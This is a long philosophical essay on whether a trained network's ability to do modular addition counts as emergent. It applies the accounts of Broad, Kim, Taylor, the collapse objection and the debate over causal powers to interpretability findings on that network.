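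They also rejected Broad's claim that studying compounds in general would be useless for predicting a new one. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict an undiscovered element and the properties of several of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element in 1886 and named it germanium.

For the modular-addition network, the definition gives different verdicts for different choices:

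| Known about the parts (G) | Available theory (T) | Is the ability to add emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum, weights unknown | Arithmetic and the rule for passing outputs between parts | Yes |
| All the weights and connections | Arithmetic only | Yes |
| All the weights and connections | Arithmetic and the rule for passing outputs between parts | No |

This helps with disputes in which one person means the separate neurons and another means the whole wired network. They may both be right, relative to different descriptions of the parts. But the researchers who looked for the circuit already knew everything in the last row, so relative to their knowledge, the ability was not emergent even before they found the circuit.

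### Kim's functional reduction

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim proposed a stricter test, with three steps, for whether a property reduces to its base. In the case of genes, biologists first define a gene by its causal role, as whatever passes on heritable traits. They then find what plays that role in the base, which is stretches of DNA. Finally, they explain how DNA plays that role, through copying and the making of proteins.

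In *Sixteen Years Later*, Sartenaer (2015) describes Kim's analysis of emergence as combining supervenience and functional irreducibility. On this analysis, an emergent property depends on its base but cannot be explained by the three steps of functional reduction. Sartenaer considers the analysis too uniform to capture the variety of emergentist views, and distinguishes theoretical, explanatory and causal emergence.

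The network passes Kim's test. Modular addition is defined only by a role, which is to give the right answer for each pair of numbers. The trained weights play this role, and the account in terms of rotations explains how. A deduction would have satisfied Broad, whereas Kim's third step requires something like the work that Nanda and colleagues did. But Kim requires only that a reduction be possible, even if nobody has carried it out. The ability was reducible before 2023, so on Kim's view, too, it was never emergent.

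### Taylor's explanatory emergence

Elanor Taylor defines emergence in terms of explanation rather than deduction. In *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* she restates a condition she first published in 2015. On her account, a large-scale property p is emergent if and only if there is no available explanation of why it is naturally necessary that, whenever components A, B, C and so on stand in relation r, the whole they form has p.

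For the network, the variables are as follows:

- The components are the 512 neurons, the four attention heads and the network's other standard parts.
- The relation r is the way they connect, including the exact weights that training produced.
- The property p is that the network adds modulo 113.

The regularity is then that any network with these components and weights adds modulo 113. It isn't a coincidence, since a copy of the network on another computer will also add modulo 113.

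Taylor's condition concerns the finished network, so it does not require an explanation of why training produced these weights. A network with other weights has a different r.

### Does running every pair explain the adding?

A computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs of inputs in moments. Doing so would prove, from the weights and the rules of arithmetic, exactly how often the network answers correctly. If this proof also explains the regularity, an explanation was available as soon as training ended, and the ability was never emergent in Taylor's sense either.

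There is some reason to count a derivation of every answer from the network's weights as an explanation. The derivation involves no chance, and on the account that treats explanation as a kind of deduction, it may be a complete explanation.

But a proof can show that something is true without explaining why. Suppose a child asks why two odd numbers always add up to an even number. It is more helpful to say that each odd number is a set of pairs with one left over, and that the two left over make another pair, than to check every pair of odd numbers below 100. The explanation gives one reason that covers all the cases, while checking establishes the result only case by case.

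Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a related problem, although they championed the deductive account. The sentence "every apple in this basket is red" may be true and general, but it does not explain why a particular apple is red. The statement that all sixteen ice cubes in a tray are colder than 10 °C is just as limited in scope, yet Hempel and Oppenheim were willing to regard it as a law because it follows from wider laws that apply to ice anywhere. "This network answers every pair correctly" resembles the sentence about the apples if we have only a list of results. The circuit makes it more like the statement about the ice cubes, because the trigonometric rules hold for all numbers and lead to the right answer for the same reason each time.

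The exhaustive run accounts for each output separately, but it does not explain why thousands of outputs all agree with modular addition. A defender of the run can answer that it also relies on wider rules, those of arithmetic. It does, but those rules apply equally to an untrained network that gets nearly everything wrong, so they do not explain the agreement.

Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg and a round hole supports this distinction. In principle, someone could deduce from the positions and forces of all the particles that the peg will not go through. Putnam thought the real explanation was much simpler: the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is too wide for the hole. John Symons takes up the example in *Metaphysical and scientific approaches to emergence* (2012), under the heading "To explain is not to eliminate".

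The exhaustive run therefore probably does not explain the regularity in the way Taylor requires. If so, the network's ability to add was emergent when training ended and stopped being emergent when researchers found the circuit, as the removal argument claims. The change would have come in 2023, or in 2024 at the earliest if a full explanation must also cover how the neurons multiply.

### Available to whom, and when?

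This result depends on the word "available". Taylor (2013), in *An Explication of Emergence*, calls her account "perspectival" and speaks of explanations that are unavailable "for an observer or observers". On her account, emergence depends on whose perspective we choose, though she does not mean that it is always mere ignorance.

If the observer is a single person, the network's ability is emergent for a student who has never heard of the circuit but not for one who has read about it. We could avoid this by treating the whole research community as the observer, which would fit how scientists talk about what "we" can explain. But if every record of the circuit disappeared and everyone forgot it, the ability would become emergent again, even though the network had not changed.

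It is also unclear how much work an explanation can require and still count as "available". Suppose nobody has opened a pocket calculator of unknown design, but an engineer could work out how it adds in an afternoon. If the explanation must already exist, the calculator's ability to add is emergent until someone works it out. If it is enough that someone could find the explanation, we need to specify who, and whether an explanation of a network that might take a research team months also counts.

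The most capable investigator would be an ideal one who finds every explanation there is. For this investigator, the explanation in terms of rotations was available as soon as training ended, so the ability was never emergent. This view is close to Broad's, except that his archangel only had to deduce the behaviour, not explain it.

Taylor responds to the objection that emergence in her sense is a fact about us rather than about the world. She argues that some explanations may be unavailable for reasons unrelated to anyone's ignorance. For example, if one thing does not cause another, nobody can explain the second as an effect of the first. But she accepts that emergence in her sense does not by itself show that a property is independent of its base. Showing that would require a separate argument about why the explanation is unavailable.

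So if "emergent" means "unexplained by the research community", the removal argument is sound for the modular-addition network, provided the explanation is complete enough. But its conclusion is then only that researchers now know something they did not before.

### Is "emergent" an empty label?

If "emergent" means that an explanation is missing, it is a mistake to offer emergence as the explanation, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complains in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He notes that almost everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so saying "it's an emergent phenomenon" about a market crash explains no more than saying "it's not a quark". People who hear that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions, but they may feel they have learned something and stop looking for an explanation.

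Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" but accepts "X emerges from Y" if Y is a specific model with an internal mechanism. By this standard, "the network's ability to add emerges from rotations on five circles" is acceptable, but "the ability to add is an emergent property of the network" is not very useful.

The philosopher John Heil makes a similar accusation in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*. He thinks that people who appeal to emergence mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. He also finds the disagreement about emergence more troubling than the usual disputes in philosophy, because accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different things. Philosophers with rival theories of causation can at least point to clear cases of it.

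*Emergence Spirals*, a reply to Yudkowsky that appeared eighteen years after his essay, argues that calling something emergent places it in a recognisable pattern rather than explaining it. For example, the eye is said to have evolved independently more than twenty times, and the similarities between these eyes are easier to see from their function than from their cells. Several commenters on the post thought that Yudkowsky had attacked careless uses of the word and ignored the distinction between strong and weak emergence. Another searched for the phrase "the power of emergence" and quickly found respectable authors who did seem to credit emergence itself with powers, so Yudkowsky was criticising a real usage. A reader of Heil's article made a similar distinction, considering the word harmless when it points to a mechanism but harmful when it replaces one.

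The complaint is fair when people use "emergence" as an explanation, but it does not show that the definitions in this family are empty. Taylor's "emergent" tells us which phenomena are still unexplained, just as "unsolved" tells a detective which cases are still open without identifying the culprits. Broad's sense is riskier because it implies that no deduction will ever succeed. Quantum mechanics could refute his chemical examples only because he had made a definite claim about them. Heil's diagnosis applies to anyone who infers "there is something new in nature" from "we have no explanation", but neither Taylor nor Hempel and Oppenheim draw that inference.

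### Consciousness

One of Broad's examples survived the arrival of quantum chemistry. He imagined his archangel studying ammonia and assumed, in the archangel's favour, that chemistry is entirely mechanistic. The archangel could work out the molecule's structure, its high solubility in water, and the changes it causes in the nose and nerves. But Broad thought the archangel could not know that these changes come with the smell of ammonia, or with any smell at all, without having smelled it or been told by someone who had.

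The philosopher David Chalmers holds a modern version of this view. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks the one clear case is consciousness, by which he means experience, such as the way a smell or a pain feels. He argues that we can coherently imagine a creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way but feels nothing. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts alone do not guarantee experience, and additional laws of nature must connect the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes strong emergence as a relation in which the lower level guarantees the emergent property only because certain laws hold, not by absolute necessity.

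Many philosophers reject the argument. Some reply that we can imagine impossible things, as someone who knows no chemistry might imagine water without hydrogen. Others hold that an experience simply is a state with a certain causal role. If they are right, Kim's three steps would work for pain as they did for genes, and consciousness, like silver chloride, would no longer be a candidate for emergence.

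Explaining behaviour cannot settle which of these positions is right, because they do not differ about behaviour. Suppose researchers traced every step by which a language model produced the sentence "I am in pain". They would have explained why it produced those words. They might also have learned how strongly the words support the claim, since they would be poor evidence of pain if the model had only completed a common phrase from its training text. But the researchers could not tell from the circuit alone whether any feeling accompanied those steps unless they first showed that a feeling is nothing more than its causal role. They would need no such argument to show that a network performs modular addition, because a network that gives the right answers in the right way is adding.

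## The collapse objection

The collapse objection leads to the same conclusion as the removal argument, but doesn't depend on anyone explaining the network's behaviour. The objection, which philosophers raise mainly against strong emergence, is that the base already contains whatever supposedly emerges from it. If the objection succeeds, the modular-addition network's ability to add was never emergent, even before Nanda and colleagues found the circuit.

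### Sodium and chlorine

Sodium is a soft metal that reacts violently with water, and chlorine is a poisonous gas. Together they form table salt, which dissolves harmlessly. Broad gave salt and silver chloride as likely cases of emergence.

Elanor Taylor, who named the collapse problem in "Collapsing Emergence" (2015), returns to this example in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*. She points out that sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. Anyone who knew every property of sodium would know this one, and could deduce from it that salt is soluble. Chlorine has a matching property that would do just as well. Step by step, the argument is:

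1. The solubility of salt is emergent only if nobody could deduce it from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine.
2. Sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine.
3. This property belongs to the base, because it is a property of sodium.
4. Anyone who knows that sodium has this property can deduce that salt is soluble.
5. So the solubility of salt is not emergent.

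Taylor calls the property in premise 2 "collapse-inducing". It seems to belong to the base, but if we include it there, the supposedly emergent property fails the test for emergence.

Only premise 1 comes from Broad. The objection can be adapted to another theory by finding a property of the parts that would violate that theory's requirement for emergence, and asking why the theory should be allowed to leave it out. *Emergent Causal Laws and Physical Laws* (Dosanjh 2020) does this with a theory of Timothy O'Connor's that does not mention deduction. O'Connor requires an emergent property to be "non-structural", meaning that the properties of the parts do not make it up in the way that their masses make up a total mass. But how masses combine also depends on natural law, since in relativity they do not simply add up. If a law may connect the masses of the parts with the mass of the whole, it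 seems arbitrary to disregard a law that connects the parts with the supposedly emergent property.

### Does the property belong to the base?

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. One reason to accept it is that we often say things have dispositions they are not currently showing. Dry sugar is soluble, and a wine glass on a shelf is fragile. Sodium in a sealed jar likewise seems to have a disposition to form a soluble compound.

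*Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman, 2024) sets out the emergentist objection that nobody discovered this disposition by studying sodium alone. Chemists had to combine sodium with chlorine and see what happened. They could then add the result to their description of sodium and "deduce" it, but any conclusion follows from premises that already contain it. Defenders of the collapse objection reply that sodium has the disposition by a law of nature, even when it is alone, so it does not matter how Broad's archangel learned of it.

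The two sides understand "complete knowledge of sodium in isolation" differently. If it means everything that is true of isolated sodium, the solubility of salt is deducible. If it means only what one could find out by examining isolated sodium, the disposition is not in the base and premise 3 fails. Broad probably meant the narrower kind, since he held that even the archangel would have to observe a sample of an emergent compound. Fritzman also reads him this way.

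But a restriction on the base needs some justification beyond saving emergence. Excluding all dispositions would keep salt's solubility emergent, and it would also exclude sodium's readiness to give up an electron, which is central to what chemists know about sodium. Taylor adds that some collapse-inducing properties are not dispositions, so the restriction would not protect every case. According to Dosanjh, Taylor also rejects restricting the base to intrinsic properties (those a thing has regardless of its relations to other things) or to natural properties. Her general complaint is that one can always "cook up" a restriction that protects a favourite example, but then whether something is emergent depends on what we decide to include.

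Restricting the base to what one could discover from the separate parts is less arbitrary, because it reflects a real difference between predicting a result and recording it afterwards. But it makes emergence depend on what somebody could find out, while many strong emergentists want to make a claim about nature itself.

### Earlier versions

Stephen Pepper raised this objection in 1926, soon after Broad's book appeared. He argued that any emergent law faces a dilemma, which Dosanjh reconstructs as follows. Suppose four quantities describe how a physical system changes, and two new quantities appear once the system is complex enough. If the new quantities make no difference to the old ones, they have no influence on the physical world. If they do make a difference, a correct description of the physical system has to include them, so in Pepper's words they must "drop down and take their place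 among the lower level variables".

The logician Kurt Grelling raised the point about deduction, and Hempel and Oppenheim responded by making emergence relative to a chosen list of attributes. This prevents the collapse, but only by letting the choice of list determine whether a property counts as emergent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits O'Connor, who defends strong emergence, with introducing the modern version of the collapse objection in 1994. This version is about dispositions and powers rather than deduction. In 2009, Robert Howell described the problem as "pollution", in which the emergent property contaminates the base that was supposed to be independent of it.

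Sydney Shoemaker accepted that the powers belong to the parts and built a theory of emergence on this. He distinguished powers that the parts show alone or in ordinary combinations from "micro-latent" powers, which they show only in special combinations. On his view, a property is emergent if the parts need some of these latent powers to produce it. If sodium followed additional laws only inside salt, that difference would be real even though sodium had always had the disposition to follow them.

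Nothing in the modular-addition network is emergent in Shoemaker's sense. Its neurons multiply, add and apply ReLU, as they would in any other network, and they need no further power to produce the right answers.

### Inherited powers and manifested dispositions

Many strong emergentists define emergence in terms of causal powers. A feature gives a thing the power to produce certain effects in certain circumstances, as sharpness gives a knife the power to cut bread. In 2017 Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson defended such a definition against Taylor. On their account, a feature is strongly emergent if it depends on a base feature that exists at the same time, and it has at least one power that the base feature lacks. They claim only that this definition makes sense, not that anything in the world meets it.

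They discuss two forms of the collapse objection. To see the difference, suppose that pain is strongly emergent. A law of nature guarantees that anyone in a certain brain state is in pain, and pain has a new power to make people wince.

In one form of the objection, the base inherits the new power. The brain state guarantees the pain and the pain produces the wince, so the brain state is also enough to produce the wince. The brain state therefore seems to have the same power as the pain, in which case the power is not new.

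The other form concerns the pain itself rather than its effects. If this brain state always comes with pain, the brain has a disposition to be in pain, and the pain only manifests that disposition, as breaking manifests a glass's fragility. Taylor's argument about salt takes this form.

Each form of the objection relies on a view about powers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, inheritance follows from certain ways of assigning powers to features, and the disposition follows from certain ways of distinguishing lower-level features. An emergentist can therefore resist the objection by giving a different account of what having a power or disposition involves, as most of Baysan and Wilson's replies do.

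### The objection applied to the network

Each of the network's 512 neurons has the property of yielding addition modulo 113 when exactly these weights connect it to the rest of the network. If this property belongs to the base, someone who knew everything about a single neuron could deduce that a network wired in this way can add.

It is odd to credit a single neuron with the property "yields addition when wired with exactly these weights", because each of the 512 neurons only applies ReLU to a weighted sum. With other weights, the same neurons could multiply modulo 113, and with most weights they would produce nonsense. Until someone specifies the weights, the neurons are interchangeable, and each has the same vast collection of properties of the form "yields such-and-such when wired like this". Addition stands out from the rest only because "exactly these weights" refers to the whole list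 of weights.

As with Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, the verdict therefore depends on whether we count the wiring as part of the base. If we leave the wiring out, the collapse-inducing property makes the adding deducible, but only because its definition refers to the wiring we left out. If we include the wiring, we can already deduce the adding by calculation and don't need the collapse-inducing property.

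Broad's criterion allows us to include the wiring. Another reason to include it is that a neuron computes a weighted sum, so it computes nothing without weights. With the wiring included, the ability to add is not strongly emergent, but this follows from the calculation rather than from the collapse objection.

The network differs from the cases that strong emergentists care about. A neuron's disposition to produce addition when wired this way follows from facts about multiplying, adding and ReLU. If pain were strongly emergent, the brain's disposition to produce it would be a further fact that did not follow from anything else about the brain. The collapse objection treats the two dispositions alike, although only the brain's would be new in nature.

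It is also doubtful that *each* neuron has the collapse-inducing property. Fritzman gives the example of *Principia Mathematica*, which Whitehead and Russell wrote together. It does not follow that either of them wrote it. Likewise, the property of yielding addition may belong only to the neurons together.

A defender of the collapse objection can answer that the parts taken together are still the parts, so a property they have jointly still belongs to the base. But Caves (2018) argues in *Emergence for Nihilists* that several simple things can collectively have an emergent property, even on the view he defends, that composite objects do not exist and there are only simple things in various arrangements. If he is right, assigning a property to the parts together instead of to a whole does not by itself show that the property is not emergent.

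### Baysan and Wilson's replies

**Direct and indirect powers.** Baysan and Wilson answer the inheritance form by arguing that the base has the new power only indirectly. The brain state brings about the pain, and the pain makes the person wince. They compare this to a row of falling dominoes, in which the first and the second-to-last both help to bring down the last, but the second-to-last does so more directly.

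Taylor answers in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* that timing makes one domino's influence more direct than another's. The brain state and the pain exist at the same time, so something else would have to explain why only the pain has the power directly. Baysan and Wilson also suggest that the two have the power in different circumstances, since the circumstances in which pain acts include the pain. But the brain state guarantees the pain, so any circumstances in which the brain state produces a wince include the pain too.

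The distinction does not help someone who thinks the network's ability to add is strongly emergent. During a forward pass, the weights and neurons carry out every step from the embedding to the 113 scores, and the ability to add contributes no further step. So if anything has the power directly, the weights and neurons do.

**Lightweight and substantial dispositions.** Baysan and Wilson answer the other form of the objection by arguing that the base has only a "lightweight" disposition. To say that the brain is disposed to be in pain means only that the brain state is a precondition for the pain, not that the novelty was already in the brain.

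Taylor grants that the salt example involves two dispositions, because philosophers distinguish dispositions partly by their triggers. Salt only has to be put in water, while sodium must first combine with chlorine. But in both cases the outcome is that salt dissolves. Taylor therefore thinks the sodium also has the power to bring this about, though in a different way, whereas a strongly emergent power is supposed to be one that the base lacks altogether.

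This answer is not decisive, because the same reasoning applies to ordinary objects such as chairs. A plank in a flat-pack box can support a person once it is part of a chair, but few people would say that the plank already has the chair's power. If a different trigger were enough for a new power, chairs and the modular-addition network would both be strongly emergent. Baysan and Wilson can avoid this by saying that the lightweight kind of disposition occurs only where the higher-level feature is fundamentally new, and that a chair's strength isn't. But then we must know whether a feature is fundamentally new before we can tell which kind of disposition the base has.

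Baysan and Wilson's most promising reply connects powers with the fundamental physical interactions. For example, a thing's power to bond with an electron comes from electromagnetism, and its power to fall comes from gravity. They count a feature as strongly emergent if it has a power that does not come solely from these interactions. Even if the base inherits this power, its different source distinguishes it from the base's ordinary powers, so we can say exactly what would, in Howell's terms, pollute the base.

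Taylor doubts that we can sort powers so neatly. The power to fall comes from gravity, but the power to dive is harder to classify. A diver does almost the same thing physically as someone who falls, yet diving involves an intention and is not a topic in physics. We would have to decide whether it is a separate power, or the power to fall under another description, before we could ask which interactions it comes from. Taylor also complains that once we know nature contains non-physical interactions, we already have our distinction between levels, and calling something emergent adds nothing to it.

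This second complaint seems less serious, since a definition may reasonably identify where to look for a difference without supplying the difference. The definition also gives a clear answer for neural networks. Computer hardware runs on ordinary physics, and loading a particular list of weights adds no new force. Neither the modular-addition network's ability nor the abilities of a large language model that nobody understands are therefore strongly emergent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Brian McLaughlin's view that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces anywhere, though it adds that physicists have had to recognise new fundamental forces before.

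Dosanjh proposes a related test based on laws. If strong emergence exists, one law describes how simple systems change and another describes how sufficiently complex ones do, with a sudden jump at the boundary. Sodium's disposition to make salt soluble would then not threaten strong emergence. If an emergent law governed salt's solubility, it would also govern that disposition, so the disposition would not be purely physical even though it belonged to a small part.

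One could object that a single law might contain the jump, just as a single tax schedule can set one rate below a threshold and another above it. Dosanjh accepts that, if this counts as one physical law, it threatens strong emergence. The modular-addition network has no such jump, because the program applies the same rule to every neuron, however many there are. ReLU bends sharply at zero, but its output has no gap there, and the bend is already present in a single neuron.

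Baysan and Wilson's last reply is that a strongly emergent property belongs to a new object, distinct from the parts. O'Connor and Jonathan Jacobs, for instance, think a conscious subject has a particular identity that its parts cannot supply. If the pain belongs to this subject and the brain state belongs to the brain, there is a clear boundary between them.

Taylor thinks this reply assumes more than any of the others, because it adds a whole class of objects to the world as well as new powers. She also suspects that its defenders first decided that consciousness was emergent and then designed the theory to fit. Whatever the reply's merits for consciousness, there is little reason to apply it to the network. We can copy the weights to another computer or divide them between two chips, and the calculations account for every answer without any additional object.

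Taylor claims only that her rejoinders count in favour of her own account, not that they refute strong emergence, and Fritzman expects this part of the debate to end in a draw. Baysan later reconsidered the definition that he and Wilson had defended. In *Causal emergence and epiphenomenal emergence*, he argues that a property cannot both have new causal powers and follow from its base by a law of nature. He concludes that there are two varieties of strong emergence, one causal and one epiphenomenal (having no effects), not that strong emergence is impossible.

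### Skiles on essence

Alexander Skiles tries to find a principled limit for the base by asking what is essential to having a feature. Having eleven protons in each nucleus, for example, is essential to being sodium. Forming a soluble compound with chlorine is arguably something sodium does rather than part of what it is to be sodium. If the base includes only what is essential, it excludes the collapse-inducing property. There is a reason for this limit independent of protecting emergence, since philosophers also use the notion of essence for many other purposes.

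Some philosophers, however, hold that a property's causal powers make it the property it is, so that nothing could be sodium and behave differently. On this view, the disposition to form a soluble compound may well be essential to sodium, so it would return to the base. Taylor replied to Skiles in 2017 and continues to hold that restrictions of this kind are hard to defend.

The proposal at first gives a plausible result for the network. A neuron essentially applies a fixed function to a weighted sum, and yielding addition modulo 113 is no part of that. But it is hard to say whether a particular neuron's weights are also essential to it. The addition can be deduced from the essences of all the parts only if they are, because only then do those essences include the entire wiring. The notion of essence therefore leaves us with the same question about the wiring as before.

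### Fritzman on information

Fritzman accepts for the sake of argument that collapse-inducing properties belong to the base, but argues that the objection still fails. In Taylor's recipe, the parts produce the emergent property when they combine "in relation r". Fritzman criticises this for treating the relation as fixed, when parts can combine in many ways with different results.

Even sodium and chlorine can form stable compounds other than ordinary salt. In 2013 Zhang and colleagues predicted such compounds at pressures from 20 to 200 gigapascals, roughly 200,000 to 2 million times atmospheric pressure. They made two of them, NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl, by squeezing salt with extra chlorine or sodium between diamonds at high temperature. So deducing that sodium and chlorine will form ordinary salt also requires knowing the pressure, and perhaps much else about the conditions.

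Fritzman argues that refuting strong emergence in general would require knowing how everything combines with everything else under all physically possible conditions. He cites estimates that the universe contains between about 6 × 10⁸⁰ and 10¹²³ bits of information, and thinks the deductions would need more than that, as well as more time than the universe has existed. If the information cannot exist, the deductions are physically impossible. He therefore concludes that strong emergence is both possible and found almost everywhere.

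The modular-addition network is a good test of this reply because we know how much information its relation contains. The relation is a stored list of roughly 200,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits each, they take up about 6.4 million bits, which would fit on an old floppy disk. The deduction is also short enough to finish, since a computer completes it whenever it runs the network.

Fritzman could respond that complete knowledge of a neuron must cover every possible wiring, not just the actual one. The number of possible settings of the weights has nearly two million digits, so a table listing the result of each would not fit into the universe. But the table is unnecessary, because the rule for running a network is short and works for any list of weights. Similarly, a pupil who has learned to add does not need to memorise the answer to every possible sum.

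The same consideration weakens his argument about chemistry, because one equation can cover the infinitely many pressures between 20 and 21 gigapascals. His example also weakens the argument, since Zhang and colleagues predicted the unusual compounds by calculation before they made them.

Fritzman insists that a defender of the collapse objection must be able to collapse every supposed case of emergence, but he allows that any particular case might collapse. His demand may be fair to someone who denies that strong emergence ever occurs, but it does not help someone who argues that this network's behaviour is emergent, because the network is a particular case with a known relation. His reply does show that the relation contains information which the separate parts may lack, and in the network we can identify the file that contains this information.

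### Taylor's reply and what it leaves

Taylor raises the collapse objection to argue for her own account, on which a property is emergent if no explanation of it is available. She thinks the objection cannot undermine emergence in this sense. If asked why sodium and chlorine always form a soluble compound, someone might answer that sodium has the property of forming a soluble compound with chlorine. But facts do not explain themselves, as she puts it in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, and this answer only repeats the fact to be explained.

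Molière mocked a similar answer in a play where a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Philosophers sometimes argue that such answers carry some information. If we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that it probably did not take a hard blow. Similarly, we might learn from sodium's disposition that a particular pinch of salt did not dissolve by accident. But Taylor is asking about the general regularity, and the disposition is that same regularity stated as a fact about sodium.

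Skiles objects that her solution depends on a false principle about what an explanation requires. But the charge of repetition does not need a general theory of explanation if the two statements have the same content. In the network, they clearly do. The first is "whenever these weights connect these parts, the whole adds modulo 113", and the second is "each part is such that, whenever these weights connect it to the others, the whole adds modulo 113". Anyone puzzled by the first will be equally puzzled by the second.

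Taylor defends less than strong emergentists want, because a property can be emergent in her sense without being independent of its base. She points out that, unlike Baysan and Wilson, she never offered her account as a theory of independent levels in nature.

### The collapse objection needs no circuit

The collapse objection requires no research. As soon as training ended, before anyone had examined the weights, one could say that each neuron had the property of yielding addition when wired in this way. One can say the same about the neurons of a large language model and any of its abilities, including those that nobody can explain. This applies even to an untrained network, since each of its neurons has the property of yielding that network's meaningless output when wired as it is.

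The collapse-inducing property also does not distinguish between different ways of adding. If the network had memorised a table of answers, or used the pizza algorithm instead of the clock, each neuron would still yield addition when connected to the others by the network's weights. The same would be true of an added 513th neuron whose outgoing weights were all zero, even though it would have no effect on the rest of the network.

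The circuit explanation rules out the memorised table and would show that the extra neuron is idle. It identifies the five frequencies and correctly implies that removing any of them will make the network worse. It also explains how a network with quite different weights could add modulo 113, if it placed the numbers on enough circles and combined the angles in the same way. Nobody could learn any of this from the collapse-inducing property, which concerns only the final result of one exact list of weights.

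However, the circuit explanation cannot establish what the collapse objection is meant to establish, because it does not settle whether a part's dispositions belong to the base, or whether a disposition to produce something new is itself new. Two philosophers who disagreed about sodium in 1925 could both accept everything that Nanda and colleagues found and still disagree. They would have less to disagree about in the network's case, because its addition follows from its wiring, but that was already true before anyone described the circuit.

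A defender of the removal argument therefore cannot use the collapse objection to support premise 2, which says that whatever has a full explanation is not emergent. If the objection is sound, the network's ability was never strongly emergent, whether or not anyone explained it, and if it is unsound, explaining the ability does not make the objection sound.

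## Whether inherited causal powers leave room for emergence

The collapse objection is a problem for every form of strong emergence, including the view that a higher-level property has a causal power its base lacks. Suppose instead that all the causal powers of the network's ability to add come from its weights and activations. Jaegwon Kim argued that such a property is either identical with its base or has no effects. Jessica Wilson replies that a property can inherit all its powers from its base and still be emergent, as long as it lacks some of its base's powers.

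### Kim's causal inheritance principle

A brick that holds a door open is a doorstop, and it can resist the door because it is heavy. The brick's weight is a base property that "realises" the higher-level property of being a doorstop, because it plays that property's role on this occasion. According to Kim's causal inheritance principle, an instance of a higher-level property has the same causal powers as the base property that realises it on that occasion. On this principle, being a doorstop gives the brick no power to resist the door beyond what its weight already gives it.

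On a strict reading, a higher-level property has exactly the same causal powers as its base. On a looser reading, it has no powers beyond those of its base but may lack some of them. For example, a brick used as a doorstop is heavy enough to break a toe, but a rubber wedge is also a doorstop and could not do that, so the power to break a toe does not come from being a doorstop.

### The exclusion argument

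Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that a higher-level property causes nothing beyond what lower-level properties already cause. Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) presents it as six premises that cannot all be true. In Kim's example, thirst causes someone to reach for a glass of water, although the person's brain state is already enough to cause this. The table replaces thirst with the network's adding, and the brain state with the network's weights and activations.

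| Premise | In the network | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The adding depends on the weights and activations. | Dualists, who think that minds do not depend on matter |
| Reality | The adding is real, and so are the weights and activations. | Eliminativists, who think that there are no such higher-level properties |
| Efficacy | The adding has effects, such as the answer 37. | Epiphenomenalists, who think that higher-level properties have no effects |
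| Distinctness | The adding is not identical with the weights and activations. | Reductive physicalists, including Kim |
| Closure | The weights and activations are enough to cause every output. | Strong emergentists |
| No overdetermination | An output does not have two sufficient causes at once, except in cases like two rocks hitting a window together. | Weak emergentists |

Given 100 and 50, the network answers 37. By Efficacy, the adding causes this answer, and by Closure, the weights and activations are enough to cause it too. By Reality and Distinctness, these are two causes rather than one. By Dependence, they are not independent in the way two rocks are, so the exception does not apply. The answer therefore has two sufficient causes, which the last premise rules out.

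The problem remains even if higher-level events cause only other higher-level events. Suppose that combining two angles causes the selection of 37. The selection depends on the 113 scores, and the weights and activations are enough to cause those scores. The weights and activations therefore seem to cause the selection as well.

The same problem arises for a feature direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of activations that researchers treat as a single quantity. One such combination in the modular-addition network tracks cos(w(a + b)) on the circle with k = 14. Changing its value changes the scores, so the feature seems to affect the output. But researchers can only change its value by changing the activations of neurons, so one could say that the neurons alone cause the change in the scores.

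Bennett (2024) argues in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy* that Closure should require every physical effect to have a sufficient physical cause, but not to have only physical causes. The stronger requirement would rule out weak emergence from the start. Similarly, a circuit explanation can show that the weights and activations are enough to produce the answer 37, but this leaves open whether the adding is also a cause.

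### Fewer powers instead of new ones

Wilson defines emergence for a particular feature S that depends on a base feature P at the same time. If powers(S) is the set of S's powers on that occasion, her two definitions are:

- **Weak emergence:** S depends on P, and ∅ ≠ powers(S) ⊊ powers(P).
- **Strong emergence:** S depends on P, and powers(S) ⊈ powers(P).

The first formula means that S has at least one power, and that P has all of S's powers and at least one more. The second means that S has at least one power that P lacks. McLaughlin (2024) points out in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence* that S cannot be both weakly and strongly emergent from the same P.

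Weak emergence is compatible with Kim's inheritance principle on the looser reading. If someone objects that the base already has all of S's powers, Wilson can agree, because her definition requires this. She answers the exclusion argument by rejecting its last premise. S and P both cause the effect, but through the same power, so the effect isn't caused twice over. In Bennett's illustration, Inez García-Johnson wins a race, so the García family and the Johnson family each have a winner, although only one person won.

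Wilson also denies that S needs a new power in order to make a distinctive contribution. If a slightly different brain state had realised my thirst, I would still have reached for the drink. So my thirst, rather than the exact brain state, seems to make the difference. One might even require a cause to be necessary for its effect as well as sufficient. But Wilson (2024) notes in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence* that the exact brain state would then not count as a cause at all, and Closure would appear to be false.

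### Two networks that add

Four chemical forms of vitamin B12 can each perform the same functions in the body. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. It also occurs in trained networks, where networks that start from different random weights learn to add correctly but use different frequencies to do it.

Let A be the network that uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose another network, B, uses 5, 20, 27, 33 and 48. Given 100 and 50, both answer 37, because the cosines for the right answer peak together whichever frequencies a network uses.

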